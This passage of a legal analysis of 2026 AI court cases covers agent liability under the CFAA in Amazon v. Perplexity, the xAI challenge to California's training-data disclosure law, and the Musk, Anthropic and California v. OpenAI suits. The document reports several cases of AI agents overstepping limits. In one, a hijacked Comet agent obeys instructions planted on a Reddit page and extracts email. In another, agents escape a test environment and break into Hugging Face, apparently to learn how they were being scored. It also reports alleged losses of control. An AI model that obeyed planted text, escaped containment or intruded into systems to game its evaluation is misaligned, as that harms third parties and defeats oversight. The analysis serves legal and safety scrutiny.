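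The Software & Information Industry Association also filed a brief and later supported Amazon's request for a rehearing. The other two briefs came from the National Retail Federation and Airlines for America. SCC Online's list of filers does not show which side either group supported, but their members sell through their own websites and have reason to want control over automated visitors. More than twenty years ago, Southwest Airlines sued a company that collected its fare information.

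The ruling protects some valuable work. The *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) gives the example of ProPublica, whose reporters showed in 2016 that Facebook let advertisers exclude ethnic groups. The federal housing department later sued Facebook over its advertising. Investigators often need software to examine a platform this large. The brief also cites the Citizen Browser project, in which the news organisation The Markup had a panel of people use a custom browser that recorded what Facebook showed them. Under Amazon's theory, Facebook could have accused The Markup of breaking into its computers.

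The protection is greatest for people who build tools for others to run. A researcher who runs her own program gains less, because under the ruling she is the one accessing the website, and she must still rely on *Van Buren* and *hiQ*. The same is true of AI safety researchers who use programs to send thousands of questions to a company's chatbot.

Shoppers benefit too, because an agent can ignore the prominent ads in Amazon's search results and look for the cheapest suitable product. Amazon also has its own AI shopping assistant, Rufus, so a legal right to block outside agents would have let it exclude a competitor. The Knight First Amendment Institute called the decision "a win for user control".

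### Three agents

The ruling works best for an agent that follows step-by-step instructions. If a user tells it to open a page, choose the second result and add it to the basket, the user has made every decision that matters. The agent does little more than a browser that fills in an address, the comparison Perplexity made.

A second agent plans for hours without supervision. Its user asks it to furnish an office for under $2,000 and goes to bed. By the court's reasoning, she accesses every website the agent visits, because it works through her computer. But the CFAA punishes only intentional access, and if the agent guesses a password to see a supplier's trade prices while she sleeps, she did not intend that access. Under the court's test, the developer did not access the site, and the agent is not a person, so it is quite possible that nobody has violated the statute.

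internetcases' *When the machine gets you in trouble* suggests looking at how precisely the user defined the goal, whether the tool was built for general use, and whether the result came from ordinary use or from something the developer had engineered. In the password example, these factors would favour the user. They would count against the developer only if it had designed the agent to get past such barriers, and a developer may not know in advance what its agent will try.

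A hijacked agent is easier to analyse. The browser company Brave showed that an attacker could take over a user's Perplexity account and extract email from Gmail by planting instructions on a Reddit page that the user asked Comet to summarise. The attacker, who has criminal intent, is using the agent as a tool and is therefore the one accessing the accounts. Proving this depends on records of what the agent read.

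The third agent runs on its developer's servers. The user types the same request into a phone, but the servers contact Amazon. The panel suggested that direct contact of this kind might change the result, although the model, the request and the purchase could be identical to Comet's.

Educated Guesswork argues on technical grounds that where the model runs is weak evidence of who is responsible. Perplexity could install a smaller model on the user's computer, and the agent would keep working without connecting to the company. A developer could also use a customer's browser to visit websites the customer never asked for, and that traffic would still come from the customer's machine.

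Wilson Sonsini nevertheless concludes that developers should avoid direct connections between their own systems and the websites their agents use. This is sensible legal advice but may be bad for oversight. Websites find it harder to tell an agent from a person when the agent's traffic comes from a home computer, and a developer can more easily record and stop an agent that runs entirely on its own servers.

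### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills in an environment it thought was sealed. The agents found a previously unknown software flaw, escaped and broke into Hugging Face, according to Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026). METR, an independent evaluator, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test.

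If these agents are tools, the obvious candidate for their user is OpenAI, which built them, set their task and ran them with no customer involved. But intent is hard to establish, because a company's intent ordinarily comes from the people who work for it, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have decided to enter Hugging Face. If an employee had broken in to get a better result for the company, a court might have attributed the employee's intent to OpenAI, but a tool may have no intent to attribute. Techdirt reports a general view that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic, which disclosed similar incidents soon afterwards, is likely to have violated the CFAA.

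The best-known precedent is the Morris worm of 1988. Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that spread much faster than he had expected and disabled many of the computers then on the internet. An appeals court upheld his conviction because he had meant the program to enter other people's computers, even though he had not meant to do the damage. OpenAI, by contrast, meant its agents to attack targets inside the test. A prosecutor could argue that the company was reckless about where else they might go, but recklessness about access is not enough under the CFAA.

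Anthropic's incidents are even further from meeting the definition of the crime. Anthropic had told some of its models that their environment was simulated, but a configuration error had left them connected to real systems.

The gap matters most for loss of control. A criminal statute that requires intent discourages a company from ordering a break-in, but it gives the company little reason to prevent one that nobody ordered. Negligence fits better, and the Ninth Circuit left tort claims open. Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care to contain its agents and that the harm was foreseeable. California made a similar allegation when it sued OpenAI over the incident on November 16, 2026, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026). Foreseeability would be easier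 to show for a second escape than for the first. But courts often refuse to award negligence damages for purely financial losses, so a company whose data was copied but whose equipment still worked might recover little.

### What a brief on control might have added

The Ninth Circuit wrote that EFF's explanation "articulates the nature of the system most clearly", as EFF noted after the ruling. EFF's brief had divided Comet into the browser, the Assistant and Perplexity's servers, and shown that only the browser contacts Amazon. The opinion follows the same steps. EFF's contribution was to clearly arrange facts from evidence the parties had already filed.

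The arrangement also drew attention to the connection between computers. An equally accurate description could have started with who was able to stop a purchase, which would have made Perplexity much more prominent, because its model chose each click and the company could have refused to send the next direction. The Software & Information Industry Association made a related complaint in its request for a rehearing, arguing that the panel had failed to credit evidence of Perplexity's control, according to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026). It also said the ruling created "profound uncertainty" about when an operator is responsible for its agent.

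None of the filers works mainly on preventing catastrophic harm or loss of control, although EleutherAI's models support research on AI security. A group focused on those risks could have filed a brief supporting either company or neither. It could have explained that a signal that an agent is in control need not reveal which browser the agent is using. Such a signal would let a bank limit what agents do with an account and help an injured person find the developer. Retailers could also use it to shut out competitors' agents, so the group would have had to explain when a website may refuse an agent.

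It could also have told the judges what records an agent should leave. A log of the user's instruction, the page sent to the model and the direction the model returned would show whether an unwanted purchase came from the user, a model error or text planted by an attacker. The ruling treats the user as the actor, but Perplexity may hold much of the evidence.

The panel could not have turned these suggestions into requirements, because its task was to interpret one word in an old statute. A good brief might have persuaded it to state that it was not deciding the case of an agent that goes beyond its user's instructions, or to say in dictum that identification and logging bear on a developer's control. The gain would have been modest, since the panel had already left room for cases in which the developer has more control. The dispute over the user-agent string is still unresolved, and an outside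 group could ask Chesney for permission to file a brief on it.

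## xAI v. Bonta: whether a transparency law is compelled speech

Several groups devoted to preventing AI catastrophes filed briefs in *xAI v. Bonta*, though none did in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, another appeal before the Ninth Circuit. Elon Musk's company xAI is trying to block a California law that requires developers to describe their training data, arguing that the First Amendment gives it a right to stay silent. The law is modest, but California, New York and Illinois have also passed laws that make the largest developers publish safety plans, and the court's reasoning could decide whether those laws survive.

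### What developers must publish

The law, AB 2013, took effect on January 1, 2026. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the law applies to anyone who builds or substantially modifies a generative AI system for public use in California. It covers systems released since the start of 2022, including free ones, and has no general exemption for small companies or open-weight models.

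Each developer must post a "high-level summary" of its datasets on its website. The trial judge's order, excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), lists twelve topics for the summary. The developer must name the sources or owners of the data, say whether it bought or licensed the data, and give the dates of collection and first use. It must describe the types and approximate amount of data, and say whether the data includes copyrighted material, personal information or aggregate consumer information. It must also explain how the data serves the system's purpose, whether and why it cleaned the data, and whether it used synthetic data, meaning data generated for training.

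The law doesn't require a developer to release the datasets or list individual works, so an illustrator still can't look up whether Grok trained on a particular drawing. It also sets no penalty of its own, so the state would probably enforce it through California's general unfair competition law.

xAI published its summary at the end of December 2025, within days of suing. The summary takes up about two pages of the company's safety framework and names broad groups such as public internet data and third-party material. OpenAI's is similarly general, though it does say that the company began collecting data around 2018. Descriptions like these are too general to help a safety evaluator look for dangerous material.

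### xAI's three claims

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on December 29, 2025. Its main claim is that the state is compelling it to speak. It adds that the state is discriminating by viewpoint, because supporters of the law wanted to expose training data that they considered biased.

xAI's second claim is that the law takes its property. The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without paying for it. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property, and that the government may owe compensation for disclosing them if the owner reasonably expected confidentiality. According to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*, xAI said it makes employees sign confidentiality agreements and limits who can access its datasets. It later argued that even a partial account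 of its sources could show rivals what to collect.

xAI's third claim is that the law is unconstitutionally vague. The law does not define "dataset" or "data point", and its list of topics is not exhaustive, so xAI says it cannot know when it has disclosed enough. This fits awkwardly with the claim about trade secrets. The more freedom a company has to decide what a "high-level summary" means, the easier it is to write one that gives nothing away.

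### One duty under different levels of scrutiny

The outcome depends heavily on the level of scrutiny. Take just one of the twelve topics, whether the training data includes personal information.

Under strict scrutiny, protecting privacy might count as a compelling interest. But xAI could name narrower ways to protect it, such as punishing misuse of personal data directly, investigating complaints or encouraging companies to disclose voluntarily. California would have to show why these would not work, and would probably lose.

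Under the intermediate scrutiny that the Supreme Court set out for commercial speech in *Central Hudson* (1980), a law must directly advance a substantial government interest without going further than necessary. California could argue that a hospital needs this information to choose between two models. xAI could answer that the hospital learns nothing if every developer says "yes". The judge would want evidence of how buyers use such answers, so either side could win.

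California would win easily under rational-basis review. Courts don't usually apply that test to compelled speech, but *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985) set a similar one. An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost. The Supreme Court let the state require him to add that they might still owe court costs, because an advertiser has only a "minimal" interest in withholding such a fact. Under *Zauderer*, a state can compel a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if the requirement is reasonably related to a substantial interest and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome. The question about personal information would almost certainly pass this test.

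Judges disagree about how broadly *Zauderer* applies. xAI argues that the Supreme Court has used it only to correct misleading advertisements. The Ninth Circuit rejected that limit in *CTIA v. Berkeley* (2019), where it upheld a notice warning customers about radiation from phones carried in a pocket.

The requirement that a disclosure be "uncontroversial" has also become harder to meet. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer* to notices at pregnancy centres, partly because abortion is controversial. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) points out that courts have since struck down cancer warnings about the chemicals acrylamide and glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the danger. Experts also disagree sharply about catastrophic risks from AI. Courts could therefore strike down a law that required developers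 to warn customers that a model might help cause a pandemic, even if the warning was justified.

### Why the trial judge refused an injunction

Judge Jesus Bernal, of the federal trial court for the Central District of California, denied xAI a preliminary injunction on March 4, 2026. He decided the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help the public compare models. For example, before relying on a model for medical questions, someone might want to know whether it was trained on medical data.

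Bernal rejected the claim of viewpoint discrimination. He answered that the phrase xAI quoted, about data "riddled with implicit and explicit biases", came from a labour federation that supported the bill, not from the law or a legislator. That answer is incomplete, since a state senate committee's analysis also said the disclosures would help "identify and mitigate biases". His better reason was that the law doesn't let the state censor a model because of what its summary contains.

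The judge thought the summaries might well be factual and uncontroversial, but he chose intermediate scrutiny over *Zauderer* because the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside cases about misleading advertising. He found "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, but not the likelihood that an injunction requires. Evidence might later show that high-level summaries are of little use to consumers.

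The other claims failed mainly for lack of detail. *Trade Secrets 2026* (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, 2026) explains that xAI had described its trade secrets too generally. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that Bernal criticized xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals". xAI could fix this by showing him the secrets under seal. xAI also argued that the law was vague, but Bernal observed that it had used the word "dataset" with ease throughout its own complaint. He refused to consider problems that only other developers might face, because xAI had challenged the law only as it applied to xAI.

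### How earlier disclosure laws fared

Musk's social-media company X had already defeated a California disclosure law. AB 587 required social-media companies to tell the state whether and how they moderated hate speech, racism, misinformation and similar material. A trial judge upheld it under *Zauderer*. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit reversed and applied strict scrutiny because the reports would reveal a company's opinions on "intensely debated and politically fraught topics". The court suggested that a state could still make a company publish its existing terms of service. In 2025 California settled and gave up the disputed provisions.

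The Ninth Circuit also blocked a California law that made online services assess and report the risks their products posed to children. It reasoned that companies would have to give opinions on what content was harmful. The court blocked the law even though it kept those reports confidential.

AB 2013 mostly requires developers to disclose facts. The requirement closest to asking for an opinion is that they say why they cleaned their data. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit that supports the law, says nobody disputes why developers do this. That is mostly true, but a developer that filters out extremist writing has made a contested choice about what counts as extremist, and its summary would have to give a reason for the filtering.

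The most useful precedent is *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, the Ninth Circuit's November 9, 2026 ruling on two California climate laws. *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws* (Stempel, 2026) reports that the court let the state require large companies to report their own emissions and those from the energy they buy. The court blocked a requirement to report "indirect" emissions, such as those of suppliers, and a separate law on climate-related financial risks.

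The Ninth Circuit treated a company's own emissions as factual commercial information and applied intermediate scrutiny. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) notes that the judges credited studies finding that mandatory reporting reduced emissions by about 7% to 8%, but did not decide whether the more lenient *Zauderer* test applied.

The court applied strict scrutiny to the other two duties. It held that suppliers' emissions had too little to do with the reporting company's own business. The reports on financial risk required predictions about future laws, lawsuits and reputational harm, along with judgments about how climate change should affect a company's plans. The court distinguished these predictions and judgments from factual reports of past emissions, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures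 in Place* (2026).

Unless a larger panel or the Supreme Court intervenes, the judges in xAI's case have to follow this reasoning, which mostly helps California. AB 2013 concerns past facts about a company's own product. A purchased dataset resembles purchased electricity more than a supplier's emissions, because the developer uses it to make the model. But California may struggle to match the emissions studies with equally good evidence that people use training-data summaries.

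### The argument on November 18

Nine days after the climate ruling, xAI asked three Ninth Circuit judges to overturn Bernal's decision. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends, according to Popular AI, which cites Reuters. By November 28 the court had not published a decision, and AB 2013 remained in force. The appeal concerns only temporary relief. Bernal has paused the rest of the case until the appeal is over, so he has not yet made a final ruling on whether the law is constitutional.

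### The case for a right to stay silent

xAI had already pressed Forrest's question in a case about medicines. An Oregon law requires drug companies to explain certain price increases, and the Ninth Circuit upheld it in 2025. The court reasoned that the explanations were commercial speech because they gave buyers economic information about products on the market, and that the state could reduce "information asymmetries" between buyers and sellers. Bernal relied on that decision. In March 2026, when the drug industry asked the Supreme Court to overturn it in *PhRMA v. O'Day*, xAI filed an amicus brief in support.

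xAI argues in its *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026) that the right not to speak protects facts as well as opinions. Judges review rules on advertising less strictly because an advertiser has chosen to address its customers and might mislead them. That reason doesn't apply to a company that has said nothing. xAI adds that sellers always know more than buyers, so a wish to reduce that difference would justify almost any demand for disclosure. A state could make Hermès reveal how it chooses who may buy a Birkin bag, or make a company publish its internal analysis of its products' flaws.

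The power is also easy to abuse. A legislature that dislikes a company can require it to explain whatever is most likely to embarrass it, without proving the company did anything wrong. One state could make AI developers say how much conservative commentary they trained on, and another could ask about climate scepticism. Small non-profits that release models for research would have to answer too. Morgan (2026), in *Justices' “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies' Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech*, adds that disclosure laws attract politicians because companies bear most of the cost and the trade-offs stay hidden. Morgan works for the Washington Legal Foundation, a group that litigates against regulation.

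LASST replies that xAI's argument is too broad, since tobacco companies would also prefer not to mention the risks of smoking. xAI partly allows for this objection by conceding in a footnote to its brief that *Zauderer* may cover health and safety warnings because they have a long history. States defending AI safety laws are likely to quote that footnote.

The recent Ninth Circuit decisions also suggest an answer to Forrest. A state may require a company to disclose existing facts about a product it sells, but it needs a much stronger reason to demand opinions on disputed subjects or information about other people's conduct. A state could still ask many intrusive factual questions under this limit. xAI's objection is therefore stronger against laws that legislatures might pass next than against AB 2013, which xAI answered with a disclosure of about two pages.

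The Supreme Court could remove the basis for this compromise. In June 2026 it asked the federal government whether it should hear the Oregon case, which suggests that the justices are interested. SCOTUSblog's *PhRMA v. O'Day* (2026) lists two questions: whether correcting product-specific "information asymmetries" justifies a reporting duty under intermediate scrutiny, and whether companies in highly regulated industries can expect to keep their trade secrets. If the Court limits commercial speech to advertising and similar offers, its ruling on drug prices would undermine California's main defence of its AI law. Sokhansanj and Arnold warn that First Amendment rules often spread in this way, as when judges applied the abortion ruling to cancer warnings.

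### What the safety groups argued

LASST filed its brief on July 22, 2026, for 19 organisations and 10 individuals. Some of the organisations, including the Secure AI Project and Encode, work on severe risks from advanced AI. Others represent voice actors or campaign for privacy or child protection. The individuals include the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the law professor Lawrence Lessig, and David Atkinson of the Future of Life Institute, which works on catastrophic risks. Atkinson did not formally represent the institute.

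In LASST's *Brief of Amici Curiae Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology* (2026), the groups compare the summaries to ingredient labels and argue that they are commercial speech. They ask the court to apply *Zauderer* instead of the intermediate scrutiny Bernal chose. They say California has a substantial interest in helping people choose between AI systems, and they name three further interests:

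- public health, because some training data might make a chatbot more likely to encourage delusions or suicidal thoughts;
- child safety, because researchers have found sexual abuse images in several prominent datasets;
- privacy, because a model can repeat personal details from its training data.

On the burden, they note that developers already publish similar information in model cards, the documents that accompany new models. They add that xAI, recently valued at $250 billion, had not shown how publishing a short summary would ruin it.

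These harms all fall within the broad safety interest. LASST never mentions engineered pandemics, AI-run cyberattacks or loss of control in its argument. It also doesn't name the state laws on frontier AI (the most advanced models) there, although it listed three of them in its press release and its lawyer Benjamin Rashkovich discussed the threat to such laws with a reporter.

This was probably a sensible choice, because AB 2013 requires no disclosures about dangerous capabilities, and a disputed prediction of catastrophe would have made the summaries look more controversial. But if the court upholds the law only because it helps people choose a chatbot, a state that wants to require incident reports will need a different argument, because the victims of a catastrophe may never have been customers.

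LASST's brief cites a 2001 decision in which the Second Circuit upheld a Vermont law requiring labels on products containing mercury. LASST used the case to show that compelled product information can be commercial speech. Because the law was meant to keep mercury out of the environment, LASST could also have used the case to argue that a state may require disclosure to protect people who never buy the product.

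The Knight First Amendment Institute, which had supported Perplexity against Amazon, filed a brief supporting California. It argued that accurate information about commercial products deserves relaxed review, and that people need such information "as both consumers and citizens" (Knight Institute, *xAI v. Bonta*, 2026). The reference to citizens gives the court a reason to protect disclosures that have little to do with shopping. Open Markets Institute (2026) announced that it had also joined a brief for the state.

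The company appears to have made the free-speech argument in its own Ninth Circuit appeal without a supporting brief from any outside group, although Morgan did call xAI's brief in the Oregon case "excellent". *X Corp. v. Bonta* had drawn eleven outside briefs, including ones from the US Chamber of Commerce, FIRE, EFF and the Washington Legal Foundation, according to Law360's list of filings.

### What a ruling could do to frontier-AI laws

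California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to report serious incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027 but allows only 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same month and will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

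The table gives a rough forecast. A broad ruling for xAI would apply strict scrutiny to any duty to publish information outside advertising. A narrow one would fault only parts of AB 2013, such as the duty to explain purposes. A procedural ruling would leave the law in force because xAI's evidence was insufficient, without settling the level of scrutiny.

| Duty | Broad ruling for xAI | Narrow ruling for xAI | Procedural ruling |
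|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | At serious risk | At risk where the state requires judgments as well as facts | Stays in force, but a developer could sue with better evidence |
| Publish risk assessments | At greatest risk | At risk, because they contain predictions | Stays in force, but the climate ruling still helps a challenger |
| Report incidents to the state | At some risk | Probably safe | Probably safe |
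| Submit to an audit | Audit probably safe, publication of results at risk | Probably safe | Probably safe |

The court in *X Corp.* thought a state could make companies publish their terms of service, and a safety framework resembles those terms as long as it describes what the developer already does. Requiring risk assessments is harder to defend. The climate law on financial risks failed partly because it required predictions, and a statement that a model could help someone make a weapon is also a prediction. The states' best reply is that a developer can test its model today, which a company cannot do with the future climate.

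Incident reports are easier to defend because they describe past events and go to an agency. xAI itself distinguished reporting to a government from public disclosure when it tried to explain away the Oregon decision. But the ruling on children's risks shows that a state can't rely on confidentiality alone. An audit is mostly conduct, since the developer only has to let someone examine its records and systems. Free-speech law is therefore less relevant to audits until the state requires publication.

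Under strict scrutiny, a state would struggle most to explain why it required disclosure instead of using an alternative. In the climate case, the court said California could have regulated emissions directly rather than requiring risk reports. The same reasoning in an AI case would encourage states to replace published assessments with mandatory tests or limits on release, which most developers would like even less.

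A victory for xAI on trade secrets or vagueness would do less damage, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. SB 53, for instance, lets developers remove trade secrets from what they publish, while AB 2013 has no such exception. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, one of the groups on LASST's brief, told Transformer that xAI would probably lose but that a broad defeat for the state would close off "a whole avenue of public transparency". Rashkovich also worried that repeated requests for injunctions could suspend and revive safety laws unpredictably while developers keep releasing more capable models.

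## Cases in which AI safety was argued directly

In *xAI v. Bonta*, the safety groups wrote about consumers and left catastrophe out of their argument. In three other cases, a party argued the dangers of advanced AI directly in court. Elon Musk accused OpenAI's leaders of abandoning a charity they had founded to develop AI safely. Anthropic sued the Department of Defense for penalising it after it refused to allow two military uses of its models. California sued OpenAI for losing control of its own agents. The judges in the Musk and Anthropic cases ruled on other grounds, and California filed its case only in November 2026.

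### Who can enforce a charity's mission

OpenAI started in 2015 as a non-profit that promised to develop AI for the benefit of humanity, and added a for-profit company in 2019. Elon Musk, a co-founder, gave it $38 million in its first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). In 2024 he sued OpenAI, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman in federal court in California. His central claim was breach of a charitable trust, an arrangement in which someone holds property for a public purpose instead of for a particular person. He said his donations had created such a trust and that OpenAI's leaders had breached it in pursuit of profit.

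A charity has no owner, so the law must specify who may sue when its managers ignore its purpose. The San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets* explains that the state's attorney general has the main responsibility for supervising charitable funds. A donor usually cannot sue, because the money belongs to the charity once it is given. This rule protects charities from former supporters who hold grudges or own rival businesses, and Musk by then owned a competing AI company. But it leaves enforcement of the charity's mission to a public official who may be busy or reluctant to confront a large local employer.

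Musk could avoid the rule only by proving that his gifts came with binding conditions. Fortune (2025) reported that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers was inclined to block OpenAI's planned restructuring if the gifts had such conditions, but that Musk would otherwise have no standing. In March 2025 she refused him a preliminary injunction. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reports that she found the founders' emails "highly suggestive" but wrote that whether they had created a trust "remains a toss-up".

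By then two outsiders had filed briefs about OpenAI's mission. Encode told the judge that if AI was about to transform society, the public had a strong interest in keeping the technology under a charity legally bound to put safety first. Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, filed because OpenAI was incorporated in her state, and said her office had authority over the restructuring and was reviewing it. Microsoft, which Musk had sued over its investment in OpenAI, filed an opposition to Encode, according to Law360's list of filings.

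In April 2025, after the judge refused the injunction, twelve former OpenAI employees offered a brief of their own through the law professor Lawrence Lessig. They gave evidence that an outside group could not have supplied, saying the company had recruited and kept staff partly by assuring them that the non-profit was in control and would put its mission ahead of profit.

It is unclear how much the early briefs mattered. In her March order, Gonzalez Rogers wrote about the "public interest at stake" in a conversion and the harm it might cause. Encode had made that argument, but so had Musk, and it could not outweigh the doubt about whether Musk had a claim at all.

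Musk had also named California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, as a party. Bonta asked to be dismissed, partly because the Eleventh Amendment generally protects states from being sued in federal court, according to MLex's *California AG Bonta asks to be dismissed from Musk-OpenAI US lawsuit* (2025). He was investigating the restructuring himself. In October 2025, his office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) announced concessions to ensure that OpenAI would use its charitable assets properly and prioritise safety. The concessions included an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which cites Politico.

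Bonta obtained written safety commitments without a trial. Musk's lawsuit may have helped him, because OpenAI had a strong reason to satisfy the regulators while a judge was considering whether to block its plans. The commitments did not prevent the break-in at Hugging Face nine months later, although the break-in alone does not show that OpenAI violated any of them.

### What the jury heard about AI risk

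Musk's case went to trial in Oakland in late April 2026. His only expert witness was the AI researcher Stuart Russell, whose testimony OpenAI had tried to block, according to Local News Matters. Gonzalez Rogers let Russell testify but warned the lawyers not to get "sidetracked" by the dangers of AI, SecurityWeek reported.

Russell told the jurors about cybersecurity threats, misaligned systems and the winner-take-all race to build artificial general intelligence, which he described as in tension with safety. OpenAI's lawyers objected to his larger concerns about existential threats, and the judge kept those out, according to *Elon Musk's only expert witness at the OpenAI trial*. Russell and Musk had both signed a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in AI research, according to the same report, at a time when Musk was starting his own AI company.

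Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, argued that extinction was a real risk, telling the judge, "We all could die because of AI," according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios*. The judge found it ironic that Musk was building a company in the same field and suspected that many people would not want "the future of humanity in Mr. Musk's hands", but she added that it didn't matter.

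The judge was right that testimony about human extinction mattered little to Musk's claim, because whether Altman and Brockman had made a binding promise about a charity does not depend on whether AI could kill everyone. The best argument for admitting the testimony is that fear of AI explained why the founders chose a non-profit, which made it more likely that they meant their promises to last. But their own emails were better evidence of that than an outside expert's opinion. A federal judge may also exclude relevant evidence if it is much more likely to inflame or confuse jurors than to help them, and testimony about human extinction is an obvious candidate for exclusion.

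The jurors did not need Russell's evidence, because they found after two hours that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to bring the trust claim, and the two sides disagreed about when that period began. According to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*, OpenAI pointed out that Musk's direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that the for-profit company was formed in 2019. Musk answered that the breach was not complete, or at least not apparent to him, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023 removed the limits on investors' profits.

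The jury was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding on May 18. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the timing was a question of fact, and said she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot", according to Fortune (2026). Appeals courts rarely overturn such findings. Because the case was decided on timing, the trial left open whether the founders' promises created a trust, and whether a donor could enforce a promise to put safety first.

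Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI gave other people evidence to use. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition that wants stricter supervision of OpenAI's charitable assets, cited material from the case when it asked California Attorney General Rob Bonta to revisit his agreement with the company, according to the Economic Security Project. Bonta can act on that material without proving that he donated anything or that he sued within three years of a breach Musk knew about.

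### Anthropic's limits on military use

Anthropic's dispute with the Department of Defense began over limits on how the military could use the Claude models the company supplied. Anthropic prohibited their use for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. In early 2026 the department demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused and publicly explained why.

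At the end of February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. He also declared that companies doing business with the military could not do business with Anthropic. This threatened far more of Anthropic's business than its defence contracts, because many of its largest customers and suppliers also work for the Pentagon.

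Anthropic sued in San Francisco on March 9. It also filed a petition in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, because the department had relied on two statutes and challenges under one of them go to that court.

The company's main constitutional claim was retaliation. A plaintiff must show that it engaged in protected speech, that officials responded in a way serious enough to deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. Government contractors can bring this claim too. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), county officials in Kansas ended a rubbish collector's contract after he criticised them. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment could protect him even though he had no right to the contract.

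Judge Rita Lin granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction on March 26. She accepted that the department could choose which AI systems to buy, so if it objected to the limits, it could have replaced Claude. The measures went much further, and officials publicly linked them to Anthropic's attitude and its complaints in the press. Lin concluded that the government was probably punishing the company for drawing public attention to a contract dispute. She also found that the designation probably exceeded what the statute allowed and that Anthropic had no fair chance to contest it.

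Microsoft, civil-liberties groups, technology associations and retired military officers filed briefs supporting Anthropic. More than thirty employees of OpenAI and Google filed the brief that discussed safety most, writing as individuals although their employers compete with Anthropic. They argued that current AI systems are not reliable enough to choose targets on their own, and that the limits developers put in contracts are an important safeguard as long as no statute provides one.

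Lin did not need to decide whether Anthropic's fears about autonomous weapons were justified, because the designation was unlawful either way if the department's motive was to punish criticism. The same rule would protect a developer that publicly attacked the government for demanding too many safeguards. The employees' brief could help in a narrower way by showing that Anthropic's limits were a reasonable subject of professional debate and not a cover for sabotage.

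The ruling therefore protects a developer's freedom to argue for limits on military use, but the military can still insist on unrestricted use and buy from whoever agrees. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of Hegseth's threat. The ruling helps safety mainly through transparency, because employees and executives can describe the dangers of a military use with less fear that the government will try to ruin the company.

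The government appealed Lin's order to the Ninth Circuit. On April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the other statute while it considered Anthropic's petition. Its judges gave more weight to the military's control over its AI suppliers during an armed conflict than to one company's financial losses. Neither order was a final judgment on the designation, but the two courts weighed the public interest very differently in the same dispute over what Claude should be allowed to do.

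### California's case against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and its for-profit company, OpenAI Group, in state court in San Francisco. It appears to be the first suit by a state over the Hugging Face break-in, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026), which cites the BBC. Unlike Musk and Anthropic, Bonta focused his lawsuit mainly on loss of control.

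In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI puts safeguards on the models it releases but deliberately omits or removes them during training and experiments. He alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped the test environment, and that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. Bonta also alleges that swarms of agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI, and that the company has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

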